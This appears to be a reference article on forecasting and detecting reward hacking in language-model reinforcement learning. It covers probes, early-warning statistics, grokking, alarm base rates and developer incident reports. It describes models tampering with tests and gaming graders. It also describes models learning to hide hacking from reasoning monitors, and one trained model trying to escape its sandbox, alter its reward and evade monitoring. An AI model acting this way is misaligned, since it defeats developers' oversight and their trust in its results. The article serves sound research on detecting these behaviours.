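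A much larger training run at OpenAI gives a further reason to expect false alarms. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about graders and oversight during part of its reinforcement learning. In alignment tests, for example, the share of outputs that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. An alarm based on how often a model reasons about its evaluator would probably have gone off in that run, even though successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments.

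A score based on a model's answers could also err in the opposite direction, staying low while the risk rises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an earlier and a later checkpoint from the o3 line. Reasoning about oversight had increased in the later one, but the signs of reward-seeking that a grader could read in the model's text stayed roughly flat. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking did grow, but that reasoning about oversight distorted what the model wrote.

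### Do activations add anything to checking the output?

Activations might avoid this problem, since they do not depend on what a model writes. But a classifier that reads them is useful only if it beats simpler checks. In July 2026, a researcher tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic problems. The checker that graded its answers also accepted one particular wrong answer. The model never found this flaw on its own, so the researcher made the problems harder, put the wrong answer in the prompt and added an example that copied it. The hack rate then rose from 0% to 100% in about five training steps.

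A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt did better, catching every hack. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565. The researcher then required several lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that was harder to spot, but the model learned to solve the problems instead.

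This experiment used one small model with an obvious exploit, and the probe classified finished answers instead of predicting when hacking would start. So the result doesn't contradict PRIME, but it shows why a high AUC needs a simple baseline for comparison. Beigi and colleagues compared their score with the current hack rate, but their score came from the policy's answers, so the comparison doesn't show that activations improve the prediction.

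A larger study, *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a small benefit from using activations to detect hacks. It tested detectors on about 40,000 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, a fifth of which were attempted hacks. Detectors using simple features of the finished files had an average AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for activations and 0.997 for both together. File features worked better when the model could edit the tests, and activations worked better when it could only change its program. The model was prompted to pass by any means necessary, so hacks that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

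*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that activations can often reveal hacking while the output still looks harmless or ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues point out that the paper labeled each text by whether a hacking model or a control model wrote it. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing which model wrote the text, without detecting hacking.

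Probes may also depend on the text more than they seem to. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing the passages that revealed a behavior lowered probes' AUC by 8 to 38 percentage points. That study covered deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias, not reward hacking.

A developer can fit a direction without using known hacks. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks that go well or badly. They then gave finished models programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. In 85% of Qwen3.6-27B's attempts that ended in cheating, the "going badly" signal was higher just before the first hack than 10 to 20 turns earlier.

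However, an alarm set at the signal level where cheating occurred would also go off in 73% of the attempts without cheating. The signal's rise within an attempt was a better guide, with an AUC of 0.77. In GPT-OSS-20B, even the rise didn't help, because the signal was as high in honest failures as in hacks on programming problems with a forbidden shortcut.

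## Do the warning signs of tipping points apply to neural network training?

A developer can use activations and a model's answers as warnings of hacking only if they know what to look for. Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem, because they rarely understand a lake or an ocean current well enough to calculate when it will change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes warning signs that many systems should show as they approach a tipping point, whatever their inner workings. If training runs show them too, a developer might be able to predict hacking without knowing much about how it starts.

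### Critical slowing down

A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. If changing conditions slowly make the bowl shallower, the ball takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, the ball doesn't return at all.

Scheffer and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c(x-a)(x-b)$$

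where $c$ is positive and $b$ is larger than $a$. The system is stable at $a$ and unstable at $b$. Near $a$, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate $c(b-a)$. If $c$ is 1, the disturbance halves in 1.4 units of time when $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 apart, but takes 14 units when they are 0.05 apart. When they meet, the recovery rate is zero, and the two states exchange stability.

Researchers can measure recovery by disturbing a system slightly on purpose. Where that is impractical, they can watch how it responds to the random disturbances it already receives. In the simplest model, each deviation $y$ from the usual state is $\varphi$ times the last one plus fresh noise:

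$$y_{t+1}=\varphi y_t+\sigma\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random with variance 1, and $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1. The new noise is independent of the old deviation, so the long-run variance $V$ satisfies $V=\varphi^2V+\sigma^2$, which gives $V=\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$.

| $\varphi$ | Steps until a disturbance halves | Variance compared with the noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
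| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25 times |

The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one deviation and the next, equals $\varphi$ in this model. A system that recovers more slowly should therefore show higher autocorrelation and higher variance.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a rare test of warning signs in a whole ecosystem rather than a computer model. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The food web was already reorganizing by then, so the lead time would be shorter if measured to the start of the change.

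### Shifts that give no warning

Critical slowing down requires the bowl to change shape gradually, but a strong enough push can throw the ball out of a bowl that hasn't changed. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) simulated both cases. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump when they slowly removed the bowl, but not when they kept it fixed and waited for random noise to cause a jump. In ice-core records of abrupt jumps from cold to warm conditions during the last ice age, they found no significant rise in either measure before the jumps, and concluded that noise had probably caused them.

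Ditlevsen and Johnsen also argue that a rise in variance or autocorrelation alone is not a valid warning. In their model the variance is $\sigma^2/(2\alpha)$ and the correlation time is $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the steepness of the valley and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Their ratio is $\sigma^2/2$, which depends only on the noise. Variance could therefore rise alone because the noise grew stronger, while autocorrelation could rise alone only if $\sigma^2$ fell in exact proportion to $\alpha$ as the valley flattened.

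The choice of records can mislead researchers too. A noise-driven jump usually follows an unlucky series of pushes in one direction, which can raise both measures for a while without any loss of stability. Someone who collects only records that end in a jump will find apparent warnings in many of them, but will never see the similar series of pushes that didn't cause a jump. Warnings can therefore precede most jumps even if few warnings are followed by one. Experiments with planted exploits carry the same risk, because most of their runs end in hacking.

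*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) finds that common warning indicators can have severe error rates even under favorable assumptions. An indicator based on a model of the system did better, but it requires some of the knowledge that general warning signs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Can anyone predict grokking?

Grokking can be used to test the warning signs on neural networks. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for thousands of steps, and then abruptly learns to solve those too. Although grokking is an improvement, it has the same long flat period and sudden rise as many cases of hacking.

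Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 97. It memorized the training examples within about 500 steps but on average took 14,360 to grok. Every 200 steps, they measured the spectral entropy of its activations,

$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log d}$$

where $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the activations can vary and $p_k$ is the share of their variance along direction $k$. The entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. It fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network grokked.

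In all ten runs, a rapid fall in entropy preceded grokking, by an average of 1,020 steps. This lead time comes from a rule that detects a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, although the paper's summary connects it with the 0.609 threshold. The threshold gives less warning because it is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and since entropy was falling throughout, the runs above the average grokked before they crossed the threshold.

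Truong and colleagues also fit a formula for the remaining time:

$$\Delta T=245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the paper predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps, with a 95% interval of about 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The paper's much smaller error of 3% to 4% applies to forecasts made one step before the event. At that point, always predicting grokking at the next measurement would be more accurate.

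The formula isn't evidence of critical slowing down either, although the paper describes the two as consistent. The formula implies that the entropy falls faster as grokking approaches, and the experiments did not measure how quickly the network recovers from disturbances.

Tests on other networks and tasks produced both false alarms and missed warnings. In a simpler network without attention, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network did not grok within 80,000 steps. On a task of combining permutations, the rule for rapid falls gave a warning in only 5 of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to earlier grokking on this task, which left little time for a 1,000-step window.

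*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) proposes another signal, based on how strongly a network's gradients are correlated. The signal already differed between runs that later grokked and runs that did not 100 to 200 epochs (passes over the training data) before grokking. However, the main analysis measures time relative to when each run grokked, which nobody knows in advance. When the runs are pooled on an ordinary time axis, they do not show the crossing that the paper uses to mark the transition.

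### Grokking as an escape

A warning may be impossible if noise causes grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters that had to learn two features. A penalty on large weights creates a state in which the network has learned only one feature, and a barrier separates this state from the better one, in which it has learned both. Starting from random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When the researchers started it in the one-feature state, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly escaped.

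The noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. If $\tau$ is the average escape time, their theory gives

$$\log\tau=\log\tau_0+\frac{\Delta E}{T},\qquad T\propto\frac{\eta}{B}$$

where $\tau_0$ is a constant, $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. Suppose $\Delta E/T$ is 5. Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size raises it to 10, which makes the average escape take about 150 times as long.

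When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate by a factor of ten, a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the logarithm of the escape time. They kept the batch size at 64, so they didn't test its predicted effect. Because they put the network in the trap themselves, the experiment also doesn't show that networks usually grok by escaping from one.

Early warning can be possible if training gradually lowers the barrier. If the barrier stays fixed, the time already spent behind it doesn't change the expected time remaining. For example, if a network takes 5,500 epochs on average to escape and hasn't escaped after 5,000, the expected remaining time is still 5,500 epochs. A developer could still estimate the average by measuring quick escapes at high learning rates and extrapolating to a lower one. This would forecast a range of escape times for a planned run, but it wouldn't show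 during the run that an escape was near.

It is not settled which mechanism operates in ordinary grokking. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, varying the size of the numbers and the fraction of possible examples used for training. The networks' internal state changed at a fraction near 0.4, more sharply for larger numbers, and the evidence was against a merely gradual change. But Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the state changes continuously or jumps. Growing fluctuations are typical of a continuous transition, while with a jump, a network can stay in its old state until noise pushes it out. The study also compared the final states of separate runs, so its results concern which settings lead to grokking, not when a particular run will grok.

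### Chauhan's claim about reward hacking

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applies critical slowing down directly to reward hacking. Its alarm removes the trend from the hack rate, calculates the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window and goes off when this exceeds 0.7. The self-published report claims that the alarm has 100% precision and gives warnings 700 to 2,800 steps in advance.

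The results cover mathematics problems at five difficulty levels, with four ways of rewarding a model. The number of warnings in this table is calculated from the published onsets and recall.

| What earned the reward | Levels with an onset | Onsets with a warning | Average lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 3 | 1 | 700 |
| Reasoning steps | 1 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Fixed mixture of both | 3 | 3 | 1,833 |
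| Mixture adapted to difficulty | 1 | 1 | 2,800 |

The alarm therefore detected six of eight onsets. One of the two it missed appears to have occurred at the hardest level with rewards for final answers. Hacking began earliest there, at step 1,100, and reached 50.6%.

All six alarms were correct, but at 95% confidence the true precision could be as low as 61%. The other 12 combinations of reward and difficulty produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. Both limits assume 20 independent records. If the five difficulty levels for each reward come from one training run, the evidence is weaker because there are only four runs.

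It is also unclear whether these were real training runs. Chauhan labels only a 50-step comparison with one random seed as real training, but the onsets fall between steps 1,100 and 8,000. A separate study in the same report does not test the alarm, and its 24 runs of 3,000 steps each are too short to contain the later onsets.

The report doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.7 or give the length of the window. Both affect how often the alarm would go off by chance. If the true autocorrelation is a steady 0.5, an estimate from 50 measurements has a standard error of about 0.12 and exceeds 0.7 roughly 5% of the time. With 200 measurements, the estimate would exceed 0.7 in fewer than one window in 1,000. If the threshold was chosen after looking at these same records, the absence of false alarms in them doesn't test the threshold.

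The alarm also uses autocorrelation without variance, which Ditlevsen and Johnsen consider invalid. If the trend removal is imperfect, a slow rise in the hack rate can produce high autocorrelation because neighboring measurements then lie on the same side of the fitted trend. The alarm may therefore have detected the beginning of hacking instead of a loss of stability. That could still be useful, but a developer who can measure the hack rate could check directly whether it is rising.

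### A detector that failed on new runs

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) shows how easily a few runs can produce a convincing warning sign. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, on 872 attempts by human pilots to land a simulated moon lander. A planner then used these predictions to choose actions. Prediction accuracy is the proxy, and the landing score is the true reward. In one run, the smoothed score peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the model's predictions kept improving.

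An earlier version of the paper claimed that an internal measurement could predict this. The measurement is roughly the share of the model's reward prediction that depends on things future observations can reveal. Its correlation with the landing score was −0.71 in the first run, the lowest of any run, and reached 0.79 in another. Both the runs that collapsed and the runs that stayed healthy included positive and negative correlations.

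Smolyanskiy and Shock then settled on a detector using their 19 existing runs. It flagged a run if the smoothed measurement fell more than 0.05 below its highest earlier value. In two collapsed runs the measurement fell by 0.061 and 0.064, while in healthy runs it never fell by more than 0.044. On 13 new runs, the unchanged detector caught two collapses, missed seven and gave one false alarm.

They also searched 108 other summaries of the model and its data. The best summary's correlation with the outcome had an absolute value of 0.82, but when they shuffled the outcomes among the runs, the best of 108 could reach a similar correlation by chance. On 12 new runs, the same summary's correlations with two measures of the outcome were only −0.17 and −0.09. They withdrew the claim of prediction and recommend testing the planner directly on a small number of landings.

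Some of the difference between runs came from tiny details of the computation. Two runs used the same data, settings and random seed, but the one on an older type of graphics processor collapsed and the one on a newer type did not. A forecast based only on the data, settings and seed would have been the same for both.

The study shows why researchers should set an alarm's threshold in advance and then test it on new runs, neither of which Chauhan reports doing. It doesn't refute Chauhan's alarm, because it didn't examine reward hacking in a language model and its 108 summaries were averages, final values, drops and trends, not autocorrelations.

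### Variance peaks during the takeover

Variance might seem a better indicator than autocorrelation. In Prime Intellect's experiments with the planted word "silver", the variance of the hidden reward within groups of rollouts rose steeply as the word spread. In every run that turned to hacking, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeover, when 34% to 58% of outputs contained the word.

The timing follows from arithmetic. As with any pass-or-fail reward, the variance at a hack rate of $h$ is

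$$h(1-h).$$

If a fraction $h$ of the outputs contain the word, the variance in whether an output contains it is $h(1-h)$, which is greatest at $h=0.5$. Prime Intellect defined the takeover as the point where the word passed 50% of outputs and stayed above it, so a peak in the variance can't warn of the takeover in advance. A developer who can calculate this variance also already knows the hack rate, $h$.

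The same arithmetic can produce a rise in variance that looks like critical slowing down, even if stability hasn't changed. If a developer estimates the hack rate $h$ from 128 independent rollouts, the estimate has a variance of $h(1-h)/128$. This variance grows ninefold as the hack rate rises from 1% to 10%, more than the 5.3-fold increase in the table for $\varphi=0.9$. A fair test would subtract the expected sampling variance before looking for a rise.

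### Was the honest state ever stable?

The following argument is this reference's own and not a published result. Critical slowing down precedes a loss of stability, so it can't occur if the honest state was never stable. If the odds of an exploit grow at a constant rate $r$, as in the simplest model of amplification, the hack rate follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=rh(1-h).$$

When training favors the exploit whenever the policy samples it, $r$ is positive from the first step, so a small rise in the hack rate leads to a larger one instead of fading. The hack rate grows slowly at first only because it starts so close to zero. With $r=0.22$, each tenfold reduction in the starting rate delays the rise by about 10 steps. The policy's stability doesn't change during that delay, so slower recovery can't serve as a warning.

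The argument depends on $r$ staying positive, and there are at least two ways in which it might not.

| Situation | Is the honest state stable? | Could critical slowing down appear? |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit gains from the start | Never | No |
| The exploit gains only above a certain hack rate | Against small disturbances | Only if training gradually lowers that rate |
| The exploit loses at first and gains later | At first | Yes |

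The second situation is plausible because training can make a rarely sampled behavior even rarer, as it did in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments. A series of batches might then, by chance, make an exploit common enough that further training makes it more common. This would resemble Ersoy and Wiesner's escape from a trap, and a single run might give no warning of it.

The third situation is the best candidate for an early warning. Prime Intellect's planted word spread faster when the model could not improve at the visible task, so an exploit might die out early in training, while honest improvement is still possible, and spread once that improvement stalls. Small increases in the hack rate would take longer to fade as $r$ rose toward zero, with $\varphi$ increasing from about 0.82 at $r=-0.2$ to about 0.98 at $r=-0.02$.

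A developer would struggle to detect high autocorrelation in the hack rate. Suppose the underlying rate averages 1% and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Sampling 128 rollouts per step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Even if the true autocorrelation were 0.98, the measured autocorrelation would be about 0.10, below Chauhan's threshold of 0.7.

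The hack rate could also stay low for some time after the low-hacking state becomes unstable. If $r$ is −0.05 for 100 steps, the odds of the exploit shrink by a factor of about 150. If $r$ then jumps to 0.22, the odds take about 23 steps to return to their original level. During those steps, checking whether a known exploit earns more than the average rollout would be more informative than analyzing fluctuations in the hack rate.

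Developers could also disturb the policy deliberately, which ecologists often can't do with a lake. They could fine-tune copies of successive checkpoints on a few examples of reward hacking, continue training each copy on the planned reward, and measure how quickly the hacking fades or grows. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar at a single point. They fine-tuned models on data containing a few hacks, and later reinforcement learning amplified the hacking in some models but not in others. If hacking faded more slowly at each successive checkpoint, that would be direct evidence of critical slowing down, though only for the exploit in the examples.

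## How far can a forecast be trusted in a real training run?

Most published tests of forecasts use small models, repeat each run several times and count exploits that the researchers already know about. A developer training a large model may do the main run only once, without knowing which exploit to count. A forecasting method that did well in the tests could still mislead that developer, partly because two runs of the same setup can end differently.

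### How much depends on the seed

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model interfere with its own tests. The setup closely resembles Deng and colleagues' test-tampering environment, with the same rewards and number of problems. Each experiment had ten runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. A run counted as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers.

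On a set of hard problems, where the model initially scored 20%, all ten runs turned to hacking. On an easier set, where it initially scored 49%, six of ten runs did, and they began about 70 steps later on average. When the researchers extended the easier runs to 800 steps, the hack rates hardly changed, so the four runs that didn't hack were probably not just slower to start.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of these shares. At 95% confidence, the true share of runs that hack could be anywhere from 26% to 88% on the easier problems, and as low as 74% on the hard ones.

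The seed in these experiments also sets the order of the problems, and Deng and colleagues found that this order can shift the onset considerably. A forecaster who knew the order might therefore predict some of the difference between seeds. The rest comes from sampling answers randomly, which is much harder to account for before the run.

Suppose a recipe leads to hacking in 60% of its runs. A yes-or-no forecast based only on the recipe will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A single trial run has a 40% chance of showing no hacking, and there is a 32% chance that most of five trial runs will show none. SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by only about 11% on average, but for such a recipe, a median alone would leave out the chance that hacking never begins.

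A single production run is also a weak test of a forecast. If one forecaster gives hacking a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, seeing hacking in the run favors the second by a factor of only 1.5. Seeing none would favor the first by a factor of four, but even that could easily be luck.

### When hacking fails to appear

Forecasts can also predict hacking that doesn't happen. The blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to train a hacking policy with reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played Wordle, a game in which the player tries to guess a secret word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The proxy gave points for finding letters, while the true reward was higher for solving the game in fewer turns.

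The researcher increased the exploit's reward from one run to the next and wrongly predicted hacking before each of the last four runs. In the sixth run, the proxy added up the points from every turn, so a player who dragged out the game could earn about 1.2 points more than a fast solver, who earned about 2. In 200 games played before training, longer games already tended to earn more, so training should have led the policy to drag games out more. Yet the final policy's average letter score barely changed, from 0.407 to 0.405. A seventh run, without a KL penalty, also produced no hacking.

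The sixth run seemed to turn to hacking for a while. The average game lengthened to 5.38 turns and then 6.00 between groups 60 and 80, but was down to 3.75 by group 100. All three averages are consistent with eight games each, and the researcher's training method used groups of eight games with the same secret word. Each average may therefore come from a single word, and a hard word would lengthen the games even if the policy hadn't changed. An alarm based on game length would have gone off whether the cause was hacking or a hard word.

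The runs were also very short. If each group had eight games, 100 groups contained 800 games, about as many rollouts as three training steps in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The result shows that finding a high-reward exploit in the initial samples is not enough to predict hacking within a given run. Like EleutherAI's failed attempts to elicit hacking, it doesn't show that longer training would have avoided it.

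The researcher then fine-tuned models directly on games that exploited the proxy. One model met the criterion for hacking because its true reward was 0.051 below the original model's. Two repeats of the same training, evaluated more carefully, gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002, so the researcher withdrew the label. A forecast of hacking scored against that label would have been counted as a success when it was a false alarm.

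### Why most alarms would be false

Alarms during training face a further difficulty, because few checkpoints come just before an onset. Suppose a developer has 10,000 checkpoints from many runs, and 1% of them precede an onset. An alarm goes off at 82% of those 100 checkpoints and at 10% of the other 9,900. That makes 82 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are right. In general,

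$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the share of checkpoints that precede an onset, $s$ is the share of those at which the alarm goes off, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate at the others. The table keeps $s$ at 82%.

| Checkpoints that precede an onset | Alarms that are right, 10% false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
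| 10% | 48% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8% |

Alarms therefore look better in experiments, where hacking is usually common, than they would in production. For example, Akter and colleagues' detectors had 72% precision in a test where 17% of outputs were gaming the judge. If only 1% were, precision would fall to about 11%.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more onsets. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, 45% of alarms would be correct, even if the alarm still missed 18 onsets. Catching all 100 onsets while keeping the 10% rate would hardly help, because only 9% of alarms would be correct.

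A developer could also wait for two alarms in a row. If errors at neighboring checkpoints were independent, about 40% of these double alarms would be correct. But the same cause often produces false alarms at consecutive checkpoints. For example, Beigi and colleagues' score stayed above its threshold even after hacking had almost stopped, so waiting for more alarms would not have helped.

### When a poor alarm is still useful

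An alarm that is usually wrong can still show a developer where to look. In the 1% example, the chance that an onset is near rises to about 8% after an alarm and falls to 0.2% without one. If the checks were reliable, a developer who checked only the 1,072 checkpoints with alarms would find 82 of the 100 onsets with about a tenth of the work of checking all 10,000.

This means about 13 responses for each onset caught, so the alarm is worth using if catching an onset early saves more than 13 times the resources that one response uses. Saving an extra checkpoint or running a strict test on a few hundred stored outputs could easily meet that condition, but stopping a large run for a week might not.

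A developer can therefore start with a response that takes little effort and use a more demanding one only if the first finds a problem. Suppose a strict test confirms 90% of the correct alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 74 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 88% of the more demanding responses would be justified. This works only if the strict test doesn't make the same mistakes as the alarm and some exploits are already present. A sample of 500 outputs would contain about five exploits at a hack rate of 1%, but probably none at 0.01%.

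### Exploits that nobody has listed

The strict test and any grader, list of patterns or probe that a forecast relies on must also be able to detect the exploit. If training leads to an exploit that the grader doesn't detect, the grader may label those outputs as legitimate successes. The measured hack rate would then stay near zero while the exploit spread, and a forecast of the onset would be about a different exploit.

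Measuring the true reward helps only if the gold evaluator rejects the new exploit. Suppose a policy solves 50% of its problems honestly, and then an exploit that both the proxy and the gold evaluator accept spreads to 30% of outputs. Honest solutions fall to 35%, but the gold score rises to 65% because it counts the exploits too. A curve fitted to the gold scores would place the turning point later in training, although the policy has already passed it. KL divergence and entropy can be computed without knowing which exploits to look for, but a rare exploit hardly changes them.

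In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compare the problem to zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that defenders don't yet know about. They warn that detectors tuned to a fixed collection of known hacks will miss new ones, and recommend training "hacker models" to generate unfamiliar exploits. These models would add to the collection, but, like any deliberate attacker, they might miss exploits that begin as accidents. In a report on using Claude to develop alignment methods, Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

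Developers can at least estimate how incomplete their list of exploits is. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen species, uses the share of finds that are the only one of their type. If an audit finds 60 exploits and 6 are the only one of their type, about 10% of further exploits should belong to types not yet seen. In EleutherAI's sample of roughly 10,000 attempts at its first checkpoint, the only two exploits were of different types, so the estimate would have been 100%. Two exploits are too few for a precise estimate, but this one would have correctly suggested that other types remained to be found. The method can't account for exploits that the audit fails to recognize.

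### How acting on a forecast changes the run

If a developer repairs the evaluator after a warning and no hacking follows, either the repair worked or the warning was false. The developer cannot know which, because the forecast was about what would happen without the repair. In the 1% example, a developer who intervened at every alarm could not tell the 82 correct alarms from the 990 false ones. The developer would still see hacking that began without an alarm, and so could count the missed cases but not the false alarms.

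One solution is to pick some alarms at random and, for each, keep training an isolated copy of the model without intervening. Doing this for 5% of the alarms would take about 54 extra runs, and hacking would develop in only about four of them. That takes a lot of compute for a large model, and it means deliberately letting the hacking develop, so it is more practical with small models.

Forecasts can also become less reliable when developers use them to choose a recipe. Suppose ten recipes all have a true median onset at step 200, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 25 steps. The latest of the ten forecasts will average about step 238. A developer who picked that recipe and stopped at step 220 would expect to be safe, but more than half of runs with that recipe would already have reached the onset. The Wordle researcher's withdrawn label shows a related problem,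 since the most favorable of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

Wang and colleagues warn that indicators used for early stopping or as penalties come under optimization pressure, so Goodhart's law applies to them too. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs use an exploit and a detector catches 90% of those. Penalizing the detected outputs removes their advantage, but the undetected ones, 0.1% of all outputs, still earn the full reward, and training reinforces whatever makes them hard to detect.

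The unrecognized version of the exploit would spread to half of all outputs in about 31 steps if it grew at the constant rate fitted to Prime Intellect's planted word. Without the penalty, the exploit as a whole would have reached that level in about 21 steps. The penalty would therefore delay the exploit by about ten steps, but the developer would lose the detector's warning, because the detector would register almost no hacking the whole time.

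The survey cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which this happened. A monitor that read models' reasoning detected reward hacking in programming tasks better than one given only their actions. Once the training reward included the monitor's judgments, the models could learn to keep hacking without revealing it in their reasoning.

Early stopping is different because it doesn't change the reward, so it can't push the policy to evade the alarm within a single run. Choosing between runs can still favor evasion. Suppose half of all runs hack, and the alarm goes off in 82% of those and 10% of the others. If developers discard every run with an alarm, about 17% of the runs they keep will still be hacking. If they then reuse the settings from the kept runs, they may favor recipes that produce hacking the alarm can't detect.

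Wang and colleagues recommend indicators that are hard for a policy to change while it continues to hack. One example is energy loss, a drop in the size of the activations in the policy's final layer. They describe it as a reliable sign that the policy is ignoring the prompt, and one that takes little compute to measure. But their survey also lists methods that penalize energy loss during training. A developer who used such a penalty would be training the policy to keep energy loss low, and would need another measurement to check whether hacking had decreased. That measurement would have to be kept out of the reward and not used to choose between runs.

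### What developers report about their own training

Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of these problems in production in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31 after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in the spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its automatic tools and human reviewers could check them for faulty settings and opportunities for reward hacking.

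In February, reward hacking disrupted a reinforcement learning run of Claude Mythos Preview. The model began writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and it piled up caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave them a higher score. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing. According to Xataka, the company was reacting to behavior that had already appeared. The saved checkpoint limited the damage without any forecast, but only because someone noticed the behavior.

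In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process. More than 10% of the environments had problems. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), these included broken tasks and incorrect settings as well as reward hacking, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how many environments models could exploit.

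Even so, problems this common make alarms more useful for auditing environments than for watching checkpoints. If 10% of environments have a problem, and an alarm catches 82% of them but also goes off for 10% of the others, nearly half of its warnings are correct. However, Xataka reports that some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings about real problems as false positives.

Missing these problems can have consequences beyond the original task. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking, then tested it in simulations. The model tried to escape its restricted environment, alter its own reward function and evade monitoring. ITmedia reports that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved comparably. When missing the onset could lead to such behavior, developers have reason to accept more false alarms.

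In its assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviors involved, including a security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. It also says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking get harder as models advance. The new tests should help with similar incidents, but Anthropic designed them after seeing the behavior they target.

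Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used production environments but is of limited use for forecasting when reward hacking will begin. Wong and colleagues point out that the researchers had to prepare the model to hack through prompting or fine-tuning, so the study can show when a model prepared this way starts hacking but not when an ordinary model would.

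No AI developer appears to have published a forecast of when hacking would begin in one of its production runs and later checked it against the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* comes closest, with a growth equation that was also used to forecast misbehavior. For a direct test, a developer would need to record the exploit, the hack-rate threshold and the range of steps in which it expects hacking to begin before training, then report the result even if hacking never began.
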